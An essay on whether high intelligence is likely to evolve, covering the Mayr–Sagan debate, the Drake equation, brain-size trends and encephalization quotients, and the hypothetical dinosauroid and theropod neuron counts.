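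Sagan argued that evolution doesn't plan ahead but that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He thought the fossil record showed an overall trend towards intelligence.

To estimate how many civilizations might exist now, Sagan imagined two curves. The first shows the chance that a planet has produced technological intelligence by a certain age. It starts very low, reaches something like 50 percent at 5 billion years and perhaps approaches 100 percent at 10 billion. The second shows the ages of Sun-like stars, which range from newly formed to 10 billion years old. Combining the curves, he inferred that civilizations exist on planets of many ages, with more around older stars. He concluded that the first civilization we hear from will most likely be considerably more advanced than ours.

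Mayr dismissed the curves as deterministic. That was unfair, because the first curve shows probabilities and Sagan allowed that some planets would never produce a civilization. The real weakness of that curve is its 50 percent figure, which assumes that Earth's 4.6 billion years is a typical time, though Sagan had no second planet to compare it with.

Sagan then argued that long-lived civilizations would be forced to invent radio. He put the chance of a civilization-destroying impact at about one in 2,000 per century, or about 5 percent over 10,000 years. A civilization of poets could ignore that risk for a long time, but not forever. To survive, it would need radar to track asteroids and a way to deflect them. Sagan described this as natural selection removing the civilizations that never discover radio.

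Mayr called the idea totally unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could be selected for electronic know-how. His objection is right if "selection" means the process that adapts organisms, because an impact doesn't cause the survivors to have descendants who are better at electronics. Sagan's claim holds up better if impacts act as a filter, which would increase the proportion of very old civilizations that have radio by removing those without it, but would not increase the number of civilizations with radio in the galaxy.

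### The rejoinders

Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes the claim that it is better to be smart. If it were, he said, bacteria, fungi, plants and most animal phyla should have evolved intelligence. But Sagan had written "other things being equal", and other things aren't equal for a fungus, because a brain uses a lot of energy and an organism that can't move has little use for one. Sagan's maxim survives the objection, but it is too weak to help him much because it doesn't specify how often the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks.

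Mayr had used the history of life on Earth to estimate the odds of intelligence elsewhere. Sagan replied, "It seems to me he cannot have it both ways." If we can legitimately extrapolate from one planet, he argued, we should extrapolate everything about it. Earth-like planets would then be plentiful and full of species, and at least one species on each would become technological well within the lifetime of its star. If we can't extrapolate from one planet, we can't use Mayr's figure of one species in 50 billion either.

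Mayr answered that we have no evidence that other Earth-like planets are full of species. Sagan replied that he had inferred those species from the same data that Mayr was using to rule out other civilizations. Mayr could instead have answered that he was extrapolating from billions of species, not from one planet.

Mayr also pointed out that only one human civilization in 20 had developed radio. Sagan objected that this civilization had also led in weapons technology. Western Europeans destroyed the Aztecs, whose calendar he considered better than the conquerors' own, so nobody can say whether the Aztecs would eventually have built radio telescopes. When one civilization can destroy others, the number that developed radio is a poor guide to how many would have done so without interference. Sagan added that chimpanzees and bonobos make tools for future use, and that a bonobo named Kanzi had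 worked out how to make stone tools.

In his last reply, Mayr said he was talking about the probability of establishing "with the available means" that extraterrestrial intelligence exists, not about whether it could exist. He considered that probability virtually zero. Sagan treated this as a concession, but it was closer to a return to Mayr's starting point, since his opening question had been about the success of the search. Mayr had also said, however, that he believed in the "utter improbability" of high intelligence, a larger claim that rests mainly on the count of species.

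### One success in 50 billion

Mayr based his count of 50 billion species on 30 million living species and an average lifetime of 100,000 years per species. If the number of species had always been 30 million, about 300 new ones would have had to arise every year to replace those that died out. Over 3.8 billion years that makes 1.1 trillion species, more than 20 times Mayr's total. His total would be right if only about 1.3 million species had lived at any one time, on average. That is a reasonable assumption for a planet that had only single-celled life for most of its history, but it is a guess. A constant 30 million species would also give 50 billion if the average lifetime were 2.3 million years. Mayr knew that palaeontologists usually find species that lasted millions of years, but he thought these were exceptional.

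The total number of species does not matter much. If we accept Mayr's figure and assume that each of 50 billion species had an independent one-in-50-billion chance of developing high intelligence, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − 1/50,000,000,000) raised to the power of 50 billion, or about 37 percent. A planet like Earth would therefore produce at least one intelligent species about 63 percent of the time. With a trillion species and one success, the chance per species would be 20 times lower, but there would be 20 times as many chances, so the result would again be about 63 percent. Mayr's figure therefore implies that a particular species is very unlikely to develop high intelligence, but it does not show that intelligence is improbable on a planet with billions of species.

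This doesn't show that Sagan was right, because one success cannot establish the rate. Suppose the true chance were one in 50 trillion per species, a thousand times lower. Only about one planet in a thousand would then produce an intelligent species. But a biologist on that planet would still find one success in 50 billion species, just as Mayr did, and the other 999 planets would have nobody to record a failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved.

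A much higher rate is easier to argue against, at least if the species were independent trials. At a rate of one in 5 billion species, the chance that some 50 billion would come and go before one succeeded is about one in 22,000. The lack of a second success is weaker evidence against a high rate because, as Ćirković notes, the first intelligent species may prevent others from evolving.

The species that have lived on Earth were not independent trials in the evolution of intelligence. A bacterium 3 billion years ago had no chance of giving rise directly to a species that could build a radio, however many kinds of bacteria there were. Only species that already had large brains, and perhaps hands, were close to doing so. If there have been 10,000 such species, the chance for each could have been as high as one in 10,000, and the improbable step would be the evolution of such species. Dividing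 one success by the number of species that ever lived combines these two probabilities.

### Multiplying conditions that depend on each other

Sagan recognized Mayr's list as a qualitative version of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised in the early 1960s to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of inhabited planets on which intelligence evolves.

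Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions have been met. The Drake equation meets this requirement because each fraction applies only to the planets left from the step before. Mayr's verdicts don't always meet it. For his seventh condition, he called it improbable that aliens would have sense organs suited to electronic signals, and pointed out that many animals on Earth rely on smell. But humans build radio receivers even though they cannot sense radio waves. As Sagan put it, "Physics is enough." A civilization that can send and receive signals, as the sixth condition requires, is therefore almost certain to meet the seventh.

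The fifth condition also looks much easier once the fourth is met. Humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, have founded at least 20 civilizations by Mayr's count, though they founded none for most of their history. That number also affects the sixth condition. If each of 20 civilizations had an independent one-in-20 chance of inventing radio, the chance that at least one would invent it is about 64 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because civilizations learn from one another and destroy one another, but the fact that only one in 20 invented radio doesn't make it improbable that the species would.

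Mayr gave no numbers, but if each of his six improbable conditions has a one-in-ten chance, multiplying them gives one in a million. If the fifth and seventh conditions follow almost automatically from the ones before them, four factors remain and the result is one in 10,000. Sagan credited the galaxy with 400 billion stars. If a tenth of them had an inhabited planet, 40,000 planets would meet all the conditions even at one in a million. Mayr's best reply was that a search can reach only part of the galaxy, though Sagan thought an old civilization might have transmitters powerful enough to be heard from other galaxies.

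People still multiply probabilities as Mayr did. The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* assigns a hypothetical 10 percent chance to each of seven innovations (the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence) and arrives at one in 10 million. The arithmetic is correct if each 10 percent is the chance of that step given the earlier ones, but the result depends on a percentage that nobody has measured. At 50 percent per step it would be one in 128, and at 1 percent it would be one in 100 trillion. The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary, and it is not obvious that an intelligent animal needs a skeleton.

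Dependence can also make success less likely. Mayr's final condition is that civilizations last, and he illustrated it with a fable. Aliens send signals to Earth for a billion years and get no answer. In 1800 they decide to try for one more century, and in 1900 they give up, just before anyone here could have replied. Ćirković found a more radical version in Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, where civilizations pass through a brief "window of contact". Before it they lack the technology to communicate, and after it they have changed themselves so much that we could no longer recognize or reach them. If this happens, intelligence could evolve on many planets and a radio search would still fail. Lem's idea supports Mayr's pessimism about the search but not his belief that high intelligence is improbable.

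### Does intelligence pay?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) defends Mayr's suggestion that selection may not favour high intelligence. He questions the long-term value of general intelligence as part of an argument for caution about building artificial versions of it. He distinguishes benefits to individuals from benefits to the lineage. He cites a 2007 study by Sol and colleagues, who found that birds with relatively larger brains die at lower rates, but also a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who found that larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction. Large brains lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and keep litters small, so a population recovers more slowly from losses.

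Klotz also looks at mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. This is fair evidence that moderately clever animals have no special protection in a catastrophe, but Klotz concedes that no species with humanlike intelligence has been through one.

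His comparison of lifespans is less convincing because it sets a group of species, horseshoe crabs, against a single species, *Homo sapiens*. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Primates would be a fairer comparison, and they have existed for tens of millions of years.

Even if Klotz is right about extinction, it doesn't follow that intelligence rarely evolves. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so if clever individuals leave more offspring, intelligence can spread through a species even when it makes the species more likely to die out later. Intelligent species would then be short-lived and therefore scarce at any given moment. That would make a radio search less likely to succeed, but it would not explain why high intelligence has evolved only once in the history of life.

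Klotz's strongest argument is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of its own species. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Simpson considered human intelligence a marvellous adaptation, but he conceded in 1964 that its value would have been short-lived if we used it to wipe ourselves out. Sagan's asteroid argument favours intelligence, since only a technological species can see an impact coming and prevent it. He estimated one such impact in 2,000 centuries. By that rough measure, if a technological civilization has more than a one-in-2,000 chance of destroying itself in a given century, its technology adds more risk than protection from asteroids can remove.

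## Isolated continents and trends in brain size

Mayr counted species as if each were a separate chance for high intelligence to evolve. Charles Lineweaver, an astrobiologist at the Australian National University, counted continents instead. After the ancient supercontinents broke up, animals on the separate land masses evolved in isolation for roughly 50 to 200 million years. The human brain tripled in size in 2 to 3 million years. The isolation therefore lasted about 17 to 100 times as long as that tripling, yet humanlike intelligence evolved only in Africa.

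Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, directs this argument against the Planet of the Apes Hypothesis, his name for the idea that there is a niche for intelligence and that other species are ready to fill it. In the 1968 film, apes learn to talk, farm and shoot after humans lose their civilization. Lineweaver replies that if such a niche existed, species on several continents should have filled it, as has happened with other niches. Sabre-toothed predators, for example, evolved among both cats and relatives of marsupials. He also asks what occupied the intelligence niche 500 million years ago, offering jellyfish as a possible answer.

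### How much the continents prove

If five isolated land masses each had a 20 percent chance of producing humanlike intelligence, all five would fail about a third of the time. The chance on each would have to be about 45 percent for the probability of five failures to fall to one in 20. Five failures are therefore good evidence against the idea that humanlike intelligence is very likely to evolve on any given land mass, but they don't show whether it is moderately likely or a one-in-a-billion fluke.

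The figure of 2 to 3 million years also understates how long large brains took to evolve, because the tripling began in apes that already walked upright and had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) found that primate brains had been growing relative to bodies for more than 55 million years. A lineage that started from small, shrew-like mammals on an isolated continent would have had to go through both this long increase and the later tripling. The periods of isolation are only about one to four times as long as the 55 million years the human lineage needed.

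The land masses also differed in size and in the animals they started with. New Zealand is small and had almost no land mammals except bats, so its lack of a toolmaking civilization is hardly surprising. Madagascar and South America are better tests because primates reached both of them. Lemurs probably arrived in Madagascar more than 50 million years ago, and monkeys crossed from Africa to South America some 30 to 40 million years ago. Both groups had grasping hands, but neither produced a humanlike species. This is the best evidence for Lineweaver's view, since it suggests that even a primate body and tens of millions of years are not enough. But there are only two such cases, and the crossings show that the isolation was incomplete.

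The continents were not independent runs of evolution either. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the marsupial and placental lineages split around 147 to 160 million years ago, so the mammals of Australia and Africa inherited their basic brain from the same ancestors. Lineweaver himself uses this kind of argument against lists of convergent traits. He calculates that the lineages that evolved eyes separately have been apart for only about 12 percent of the history of life. By the same calculation, the continents have been apart for between 1 and 5 percent of it. Their five failures may have a common cause, in which case they are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. The test also can't measure how hard heads and brains were to evolve, because every continent started with animals that had both.

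Ćirković suggests that the first intelligent species may prevent others from appearing, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the same possibility. This could explain why no rival has appeared since people spread around the world, but not why Australia and South America had no intelligent species during the tens of millions of years before people arrived.

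Some land masses where humanlike intelligence did not evolve still have animals that use tools. Capuchin monkeys in Brazil crack nuts with stone hammers, and crows on the Pacific island of New Caledonia make tools for extracting insects. Lineweaver's test concerns humanlike intelligence, but these animals provide some evidence that complex cognition below that level evolves more easily.

### Measuring brains against bodies

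Sagan claimed that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. Lineweaver traces this claim to Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skull cavities of living and fossil animals. Large animals tend to have large brains whether or not they are clever, so Jerison accounted for body size with the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for its body mass.

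*Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales* (Marino, McShea and Uhen, 2004) gives Jerison's formula for expected brain mass in grams as 0.12 × (body mass in grams)^0.67. For a 65-kilogram person, 65,000^0.67 is about 1,680, so the expected brain mass is about 201 grams. A typical human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the EQ is 1,350 ÷ 201, or 6.7. The whale figures below come from the measurements by Marino and her co-authors.

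| Animal | Body mass | Expected brain | Actual brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 201 g | 1,350 g | 6.7 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 207 kg | 437 g | 1,759 g | 4.0 |
| Sperm whale | 35,600 kg | 13,770 g | 8,000 g | 0.58 |

The sperm whale has a brain six times as heavy as a human's and an EQ below that of the average mammal, but few people would conclude that it is less intelligent than a mouse of average EQ. EQ also depends on the formula used. With another common version, based on an exponent of 0.75, the dolphin's EQ falls to 3.3 and the sperm whale's to 0.32.

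Venditti and his co-authors argue that any encephalization quotient (EQ) based on a single power of body mass is wrong for large animals. Using data from 1,504 mammal species, they found that expected brain mass increases with body mass about 44 percent more slowly among the largest mammals than among the smallest. No single power can describe that relationship, so the usual formulas overestimate the expected brain mass of a whale or an elephant. EQ also ignores the number of nerve cells in a brain, which researchers can count in living species but not in fossils.

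### Elephants' noses

Jerison plotted relative brain size in groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years, and the line leading to humans rises steeply. Lineweaver thinks this is to be expected when a trait is chosen because humans have an extreme value of it. Elephants, for example, have the longest noses among their relatives. A plot of a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length, would rise just as steeply along the line leading to elephants, but that wouldn't mean evolution tends to lengthen noses. Humans also have very small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that process smell, and a plot of their size would show them shrinking over time.

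Most of the other groups on Jerison's plot kept roughly the same relative brain size after they separated from the human line. Lineweaver adds that the plot gives some species their own lines but combines thousands of others into a single line, which makes the rising lines look more typical than they are.

Horses show how much a trend can depend on which species survive. Gregory (2008) explains in *Evolutionary Trends* that horses hardly changed in body size for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history, after which some lineages grew and others shrank. If the only survivors had belonged to the dwarfed genus *Nannippus*, the trend toward larger bodies would have been much less apparent. Textbooks nevertheless often show horses growing steadily throughout their history, and *Digitized endocasts and brains* notes that writers have similarly used casts of fossil horses' skull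 cavities to illustrate progressive brain evolution.

Lineweaver's argument undermines the human line as evidence of a general trend, but some other lines on Jerison's plot also rise. Birds, dolphins, and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals all evolved larger relative brains after separating from our lineage. Lineweaver attributes this to the genes and brain anatomy they inherited, which offered a limited number of ways to adapt. That is a good reason not to extend the trend to other planets. But this inheritance explains only why larger brains were possible, so something else must explain why each lineage evolved one.

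### Rises and falls in the fossil record

The average EQ of mammals has risen. *Necdin*, a review about a protein in mammalian nerve cells, puts it at about 0.25 in the age of the dinosaurs, compared with 1 for living mammals. Some writers have extrapolated the upward trend to an imagined descendant of the dinosaurs. But an average can rise because nearly every lineage changes or because a few change a great deal.

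Venditti and his co-authors tested this by estimating how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch of the mammal family tree. Across all mammals, larger relative brains went with more evolutionary change, which indicates a trend. When they allowed the pattern to differ between orders, they found a trend only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and it was strongest in primates. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

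Marino and her co-authors had already looked for a trend in toothed whales, the group that includes dolphins, using fossils up to 47 million years old. They found two large rises in EQ, one with the origin of toothed whales and another with the origin of dolphins and their closest relatives by 15 million years ago. Across the whole group, increases were only slightly more common than decreases, and the difference was not statistically significant. The average EQ of dolphins and their close relatives has not changed significantly in the past 15 million years.

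The first of those rises shows how misleading EQ can be. Average brain mass barely changed, from 749 to 782 grams, while average body mass fell from 1,654 to 207 kilograms. Under Jerison's formula, that fall in body mass alone would raise EQ about fourfold. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, argue that the sudden jump is an error. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated body mass from vertebrae or body length for the oldest whales, but from the width of the joint between skull and neck for later ones. When Waugh and Thewissen used the joint for all of them, the jump disappeared, and relative brain size instead rose about 5 million years earlier.

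The brain fills only about a third of a bowhead whale's skull cavity but nearly 80 percent of a beluga's, so the size of a fossil skull cavity can be a poor guide to brain size. Bowhead and right whales have some of the lowest EQs of any mammal, although they belong to the same order as dolphins.

Elephants fit the pattern of occasional bursts. *Moeritherium*, an early relative, had a brain about a fifth the size expected for its body, according to *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential*. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* finds that brains and bodies in the elephant lineage mostly grew together, apart from two episodes of extra brain growth in the late Oligocene and early Miocene, between about 28 and 16 million years ago.

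Brain size didn't rise uniformly even among hominins, the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees. *From fossils to mind* puts the human brain at three to four times the volume of those of other living great apes. But *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. If it descended from the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, brains shrank in its lineage. Others think its ancestors never had large brains.

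Extinction can also raise average brain size without any lineage evolving a larger brain. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares 50 recently extinct mammals, from a period when many of the largest species died out, with 291 living ones. The survivors had brains 83 percent larger than extinct species of similar size, or 14 percent larger after correcting for how closely the species are related. This gives limited support to Frank Drake's claim to Lineweaver that mass extinctions speed up the growth of intelligence by sparing animals with superior brains. But the study of living mammals that Klotz cites found that larger-brained species are at greater risk. The effect of extinction on brain size seems to depend on what causes the extinctions.

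### Driven and passive trends

Daniel McShea, who co-wrote the whale study, distinguished two ways for an average to rise. In a driven trend, most lineages change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in different directions, but the average can still rise if they start near a lower limit. Brain size cannot fall below zero, so a group that starts with tiny brains can spread only toward larger ones.

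A simple model starts with one species that has a brain score of 1, the lowest possible. In each round, every species splits into two, one scoring a point higher and the other a point lower. A species at 1 cannot go lower, so one of its descendants stays at 1.

| Round | Species scoring 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
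| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The average more than doubles and the highest score rises to 5, though nothing favours larger brains. The most common score is still 1. If the two descendants instead always score one and two points more than their parent, after four rounds the average is 7 and the lowest score has risen to 5. Gregory describes tests based on these differences. A rising minimum suggests a driven trend, but comparing ancestors with descendants is more reliable. In the passive example, a species scoring 3 has one descendant with a higher score and one with a lower score, while in the driven example both score higher.

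In *Full House* (1996), Gould compared a passive trend to a drunk staggering out of a bar between a wall and a gutter. He steps at random, but the wall stops him from going far in one direction, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Gould argued that the most complex organisms became more complex in this way, while bacteria remained the most common form of life.

The brain data fit both patterns, depending on the group. The pattern in toothed whales looks passive, since increases and decreases in brain size roughly balance. It also looks passive in mammals as a whole, because most orders show no trend and some species still have very small brains for their bodies. In primates the trend looks driven. Venditti and his co-authors estimate that brain mass increased along more than 80 percent of primate branches, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 percent. Those percentages are uncertain,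 because Gregory warns that reconstructions of ancestors from family trees without fossils are especially inaccurate when there is a trend. Still, the evidence contradicts Sagan's claim of a general trend and supports a strong trend in the lineage that produced us.

The anthropologist Lovejoy, who expected humanlike cognition to be rare, argued in *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles* that a large brain takes so long to develop that it limits how many offspring a parent can raise. He thought selection would favour large brains only in rare cases, such as primates, whose way of feeding and moving required good vision and hand-eye coordination. He also noted that most Miocene apes died out and that monkeys with smaller brains for their body size replaced them.

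Whether a trend is passive or driven doesn't determine how likely intelligence is. A passive trend can make large brains very likely if it has enough time and enough lineages, just as Gould's drunk always reaches the gutter eventually. It is slower than a driven trend, because a single lineage wandering at random takes about a hundred times as long to get ten times as far. A driven trend can also depend on an accident, which would make it contingent in Beatty's causal-dependence sense. If brains grew steadily only because the first primates took up a particular way of life, a replay without primates might have no such trend.

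A large brain also doesn't guarantee humanlike intelligence. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, though he grants that an animal without hands may be unable to build one or uninterested in doing so. In the National Science Foundation press release *Humans and Dolphins*, Marino said that primates and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) "arrived at the same cognitive space while evolving along different paths". Similar EQs alone cannot establish that. *Amplification of potential thermogenetic mechanisms in cetacean brains compared to artiodactyl brains* argues that a brain can grow for reasons other than cognition, such as generating heat in cold water. *A claim in search of evidence* (Marino, Butti and colleagues, 2008) had rejected an earlier version of the heat hypothesis, arguing that whales have large brains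 to support complex cognition, which their social lives and surroundings favoured.

The heat study also proposes that the ancestor's brain and any major changes in the environment are the best guides to what an enlarged brain can do. Early whales could grow more than 14 metres long, but their cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, had a surface area of only about 50 square centimetres. Human ancestors started with brains much like those of living great apes. If the proposal is right, two lineages with the same EQ could have very different minds.

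## The dinosauroid and other imagined intelligent species

Gould counted the asteroid impact that ended the dinosaurs' dominance among the accidents that made human intelligence possible. But if the asteroid had missed, a dinosaur lineage might have evolved intelligence instead. In 1982 Dale Russell, a palaeontologist at Canada's National Museum of Natural Sciences, and Ron Séguin, a taxidermist and model-maker there, built a life-size model of what such a dinosaur might have looked like. They called it the dinosauroid and described it that year in *Reconstructions of the Small Cretaceous Theropod Stenonychosaurus inequalis and a Hypothetical Dinosauroid*. It was 1.35 metres tall and scaly, with a large head, three-fingered hands and a stub of a tail, and it stood upright like a person.

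### The fossil and the brain

Russell and Séguin started from *Stenonychosaurus inequalis*, a meat-eating dinosaur of about 40 kilograms that lived in Alberta 76 million years ago. It was a troodontid, one of a group of small, birdlike dinosaurs. Its large eyes faced partly forwards, and Russell thought that one of its three fingers could close against the other two like a thumb. Its brain weighed an estimated 37 to 45 grams. Jerison's formula gives it an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 0.24 to 0.34, high for a dinosaur but only about the level of an armadillo or an opossum.

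Russell had drawn a curve through the highest relative brain sizes known from each period of the past 600 million years. Humans are on the curve, and *Stenonychosaurus* is close to it. He and Séguin supposed that its descendants survived, followed the curve to the present day and reached an EQ like that of humans, which they gave as about 7.5. Because they assumed this outcome, the model is not evidence of how likely a dinosaur was to evolve such a brain.

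The curve is also a poor guide to how a single lineage would evolve, because it runs from worms through fishes and early mammals to humans, switching to a new group whenever one overtakes the last. Russell himself had estimated that average relative brain size in mammals doubled only once in the past 45 million years. At that rate, the EQ of *Stenonychosaurus*'s descendants would have risen from about 0.3 to about 1 by now, the average for a living mammal.

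The year before, Russell had calculated that at the rates of the past 230 million years, evolution would need 20 billion years to get from the brain of a primitive animal to a human one. He concluded that the origin of life was much more probable than the origin of higher intelligence.

### From a large brain to a human body

Russell and Séguin enlarged the brain cavity to 1,100 millilitres, the capacity of a small woman's skull in the museum's collection. They then worked out how the rest of the body might change.

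| Feature of the model | Their reason | Does a large brain require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Short face | The face shrinks in proportion as the braincase grows | Mostly |
| No teeth | Some related dinosaurs were toothless, and a fruit-eater would avoid tooth decay | No |
| Short, vertical neck | Balancing a heavy head takes less energy than holding it out in front | Only if a tail can't counterbalance the head |
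| Upright trunk | It makes throwing and using tools easier | No |
| Human leg proportions, flat feet | They suit upright walking in humans | No |
| Live birth | Large-brained young inside eggs would need a very wide pelvis | No, if most brain growth comes after hatching |

The upright trunk matters most, because the broad shoulders, the humanlike pelvis and the loss of the tail all go with it. Russell and Séguin considered a horizontal alternative, in which more of the body's weight sits behind the legs and ligaments hold up the head. They preferred the vertical neck partly because people find it easier to carry a load on the head than in the arms. But people already have vertical spines, so their experience is a poor guide to an animal with a horizontal one. *Tyrannosaurus* also walked on two legs and carried an enormous skull on a horizontal body, with its tail as a counterweight.

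Russell and Séguin's other argument for an upright trunk was that a long horizontal body resists turning, which makes throwing harder. This assumes that the animal would hunt and use tools as humans do. They also noted that human ancestors walked upright before their brains expanded, so the large brain did not produce the posture in the one case we know of.

In *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars* (2021), the palaeontologist Darren Naish and the literary scholar Will Tattersdill explain that well-preserved hands of related dinosaurs are inconsistent with the opposable finger Russell inferred. This became clear only after 2000, so his interpretation was reasonable at the time. Without an opposable finger, the animal was less well equipped to make tools by hand than he believed.

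Russell and Séguin measured the dinosauroid's volume by filling the finished mould with sand, and calculated a weight of 28.5 kilograms and an EQ of 7.1. Its brain was about 20 times as large as that of *Stenonychosaurus*. Naish and Tattersdill report new EQs from separate formulas for reptiles, birds and mammals. The bird formula gives the dinosauroid 22.1, a human 16.7 and a macaw 3.0, although macaws have some of the largest brains for their body size among living birds.

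The macaw's score is better evidence than the model is about how likely a dinosauroid was, because birds are dinosaurs that survived the impact. In the 66 million years since, no bird has come close to a human's relative brain size. Flight partly explains this because it limits the weight of the head, but ostriches and many other birds that lost flight did not evolve huge brains either.

### Was the dinosauroid too human?

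Naish (2006) called the dinosauroid "disturbingly human-like" and suggested that its makers might as well have taken a picture of an early human and made it more reptilian. Gregory Paul, a dinosaur researcher and illustrator, had complained in 1988 that it distracted the public from how birdlike troodontids were. Other critics, among them Lovejoy and the palaeontologist David Raup, doubted the premise that a large-brained theropod would become humanoid. (Theropods are the mostly meat-eating, two-legged dinosaurs, including troodontids and *Tyrannosaurus*.)

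The evolutionary biologist Jonathan Losos has defended Russell, arguing that he set out to explore the effects of a larger brain and that his reasoning led to a humanoid. Naish and Tattersdill disagree, citing a 1984 letter in which Russell said he wanted to see how the human form might be "a natural target for selective pressures". He wrote that letter two years after the paper, so it's weak evidence of what he intended when he designed the model. The model itself is stronger evidence of bias, since Russell and Séguin gave it the leg proportions of *Homo sapiens*.

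Russell and Séguin themselves raised the possibility that bias had influenced the dinosauroid's humanlike form. They answered that dinosaurs at the end of the Cretaceous already had many features paralleling those of human ancestors, and that unrelated animals often evolve the same shape. Sharks and porpoises are shaped like fish, and some extinct South American hoofed mammals were shaped like horses. They suggested that the humanoid form might likewise be a general solution to the problem of carrying a large brain on land. At a 1984 meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Gould attacked the idea that the human form was a natural target of evolution, but Russell thought the dismissal premature.

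The comparison with sharks would be more persuasive if several unrelated humanoids existed, but humans are the only example. Sharks and porpoises look alike because water resists every fast swimmer in the same way. Nobody has shown that a large brain constrains the body as tightly. Russell and Séguin conceded that their solution might not be unique and invited colleagues to suggest others.

Several people have imagined intelligent dinosaurs that look less human than Russell's dinosauroid. In 1984 the writer McLoughlin published a large-brained dinosaur that kept its long tail. Naish's 2006 article prompted the artist C. M. Kösemen to design *Avisapiens saurotheos*, which has feathers, a horizontal body and jaws dexterous enough to handle objects. Some living birds make tools with their beaks, so this isn't far-fetched, though assembling a radio with a beak would be much harder than bending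 a twig. Russell himself evidently did not believe that intelligence required a human body, since he wrote in 1981 that octopus-like animals with humanlike relative brain sizes might evolve on a suitable planet in about 500 million years.

These designs are useful because an artist has to make every assumption visible. A biologist can write "an intelligent dinosaur" without deciding how it stands or gives birth, but Russell and Séguin had to decide, and they published their reasons, so others could see which ones came from human anatomy. The designs also show that an intelligent descendant of the troodontids is conceivable in more than one form, but not how probable it was, since an artist can draw a very unlikely animal as easily as a likely one. Estimating that probability would require knowing how often lineages like the troodontids evolve much larger brains, and all of these designs start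 with the larger brain.

### Counting a dinosaur's neurons

Two brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons (nerve cells), so some researchers prefer to estimate neuron counts directly. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel did this for dinosaurs in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023). The telencephalon is the front part of the brain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex.

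Herculano-Houzel plotted dinosaurs' brain mass, estimated from fossil braincases, against their body mass. Theropods fell near the line for living birds, and most other dinosaurs fell near the line for living reptiles. She therefore assumed that theropod brains were as densely packed with neurons as those of birds such as ostriches, chickens and pigeons. With a brain of 343 grams, *Tyrannosaurus rex* would have had 3.3 billion neurons in its telencephalon, about as many as a baboon. She estimated 2.1 billion for another large theropod, *Acrocanthosaurus*, and speculated that such animals made tools and had cultures.

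In *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues rejected both the brain mass and the neuron density behind the estimate of 3.3 billion neurons. A *T. rex* brain would have weighed 343 grams only if it had filled the whole braincase. Caspar and his co-authors argue that in most dinosaurs, as in crocodilians, the brain filled only part of it. In large alligators, the brain fills 31 to 42 percent of the braincase. If *T. rex* was similar, its brain weighed between 97 and 174 grams. If neuron numbers fall in proportion to brain mass, this correction alone reduces the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.7 billion neurons.

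Neuron density is harder to determine, because brain tissue rarely fossilizes. Caspar and colleagues compare three living animals whose brains all weigh about 0.37 grams. A goldcrest, a tiny songbird, has 164 million neurons, a short-tailed shrew 59 million and a painted turtle 14 million. They point out that living animals show no uniform relationship between relative brain size and neuron density, so a theropod with a birdlike brain size need not have had a birdlike neuron density. Their models, which account for how closely species are related, gave significantly lower neuron counts for large theropods than Herculano-Houzel's did.

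Jensen and colleagues accused the critics of using inappropriate methods, and the critics replied in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. Herculano-Houzel's figure for *T. rex* still looks too high, because it depends on both a brain that filled the braincase and birdlike neuron densities.

The correction for braincase size doesn't apply to the dinosauroid's ancestor, *Stenonychosaurus*, because troodontids belonged to a birdlike group whose brains filled nearly all of the braincase. Caspar and colleagues put its brain at 38.65 grams and its body at 47.4 kilograms. Under the formula Russell and Séguin used, its EQ is about 0.25, near the bottom of Russell and Séguin's range.

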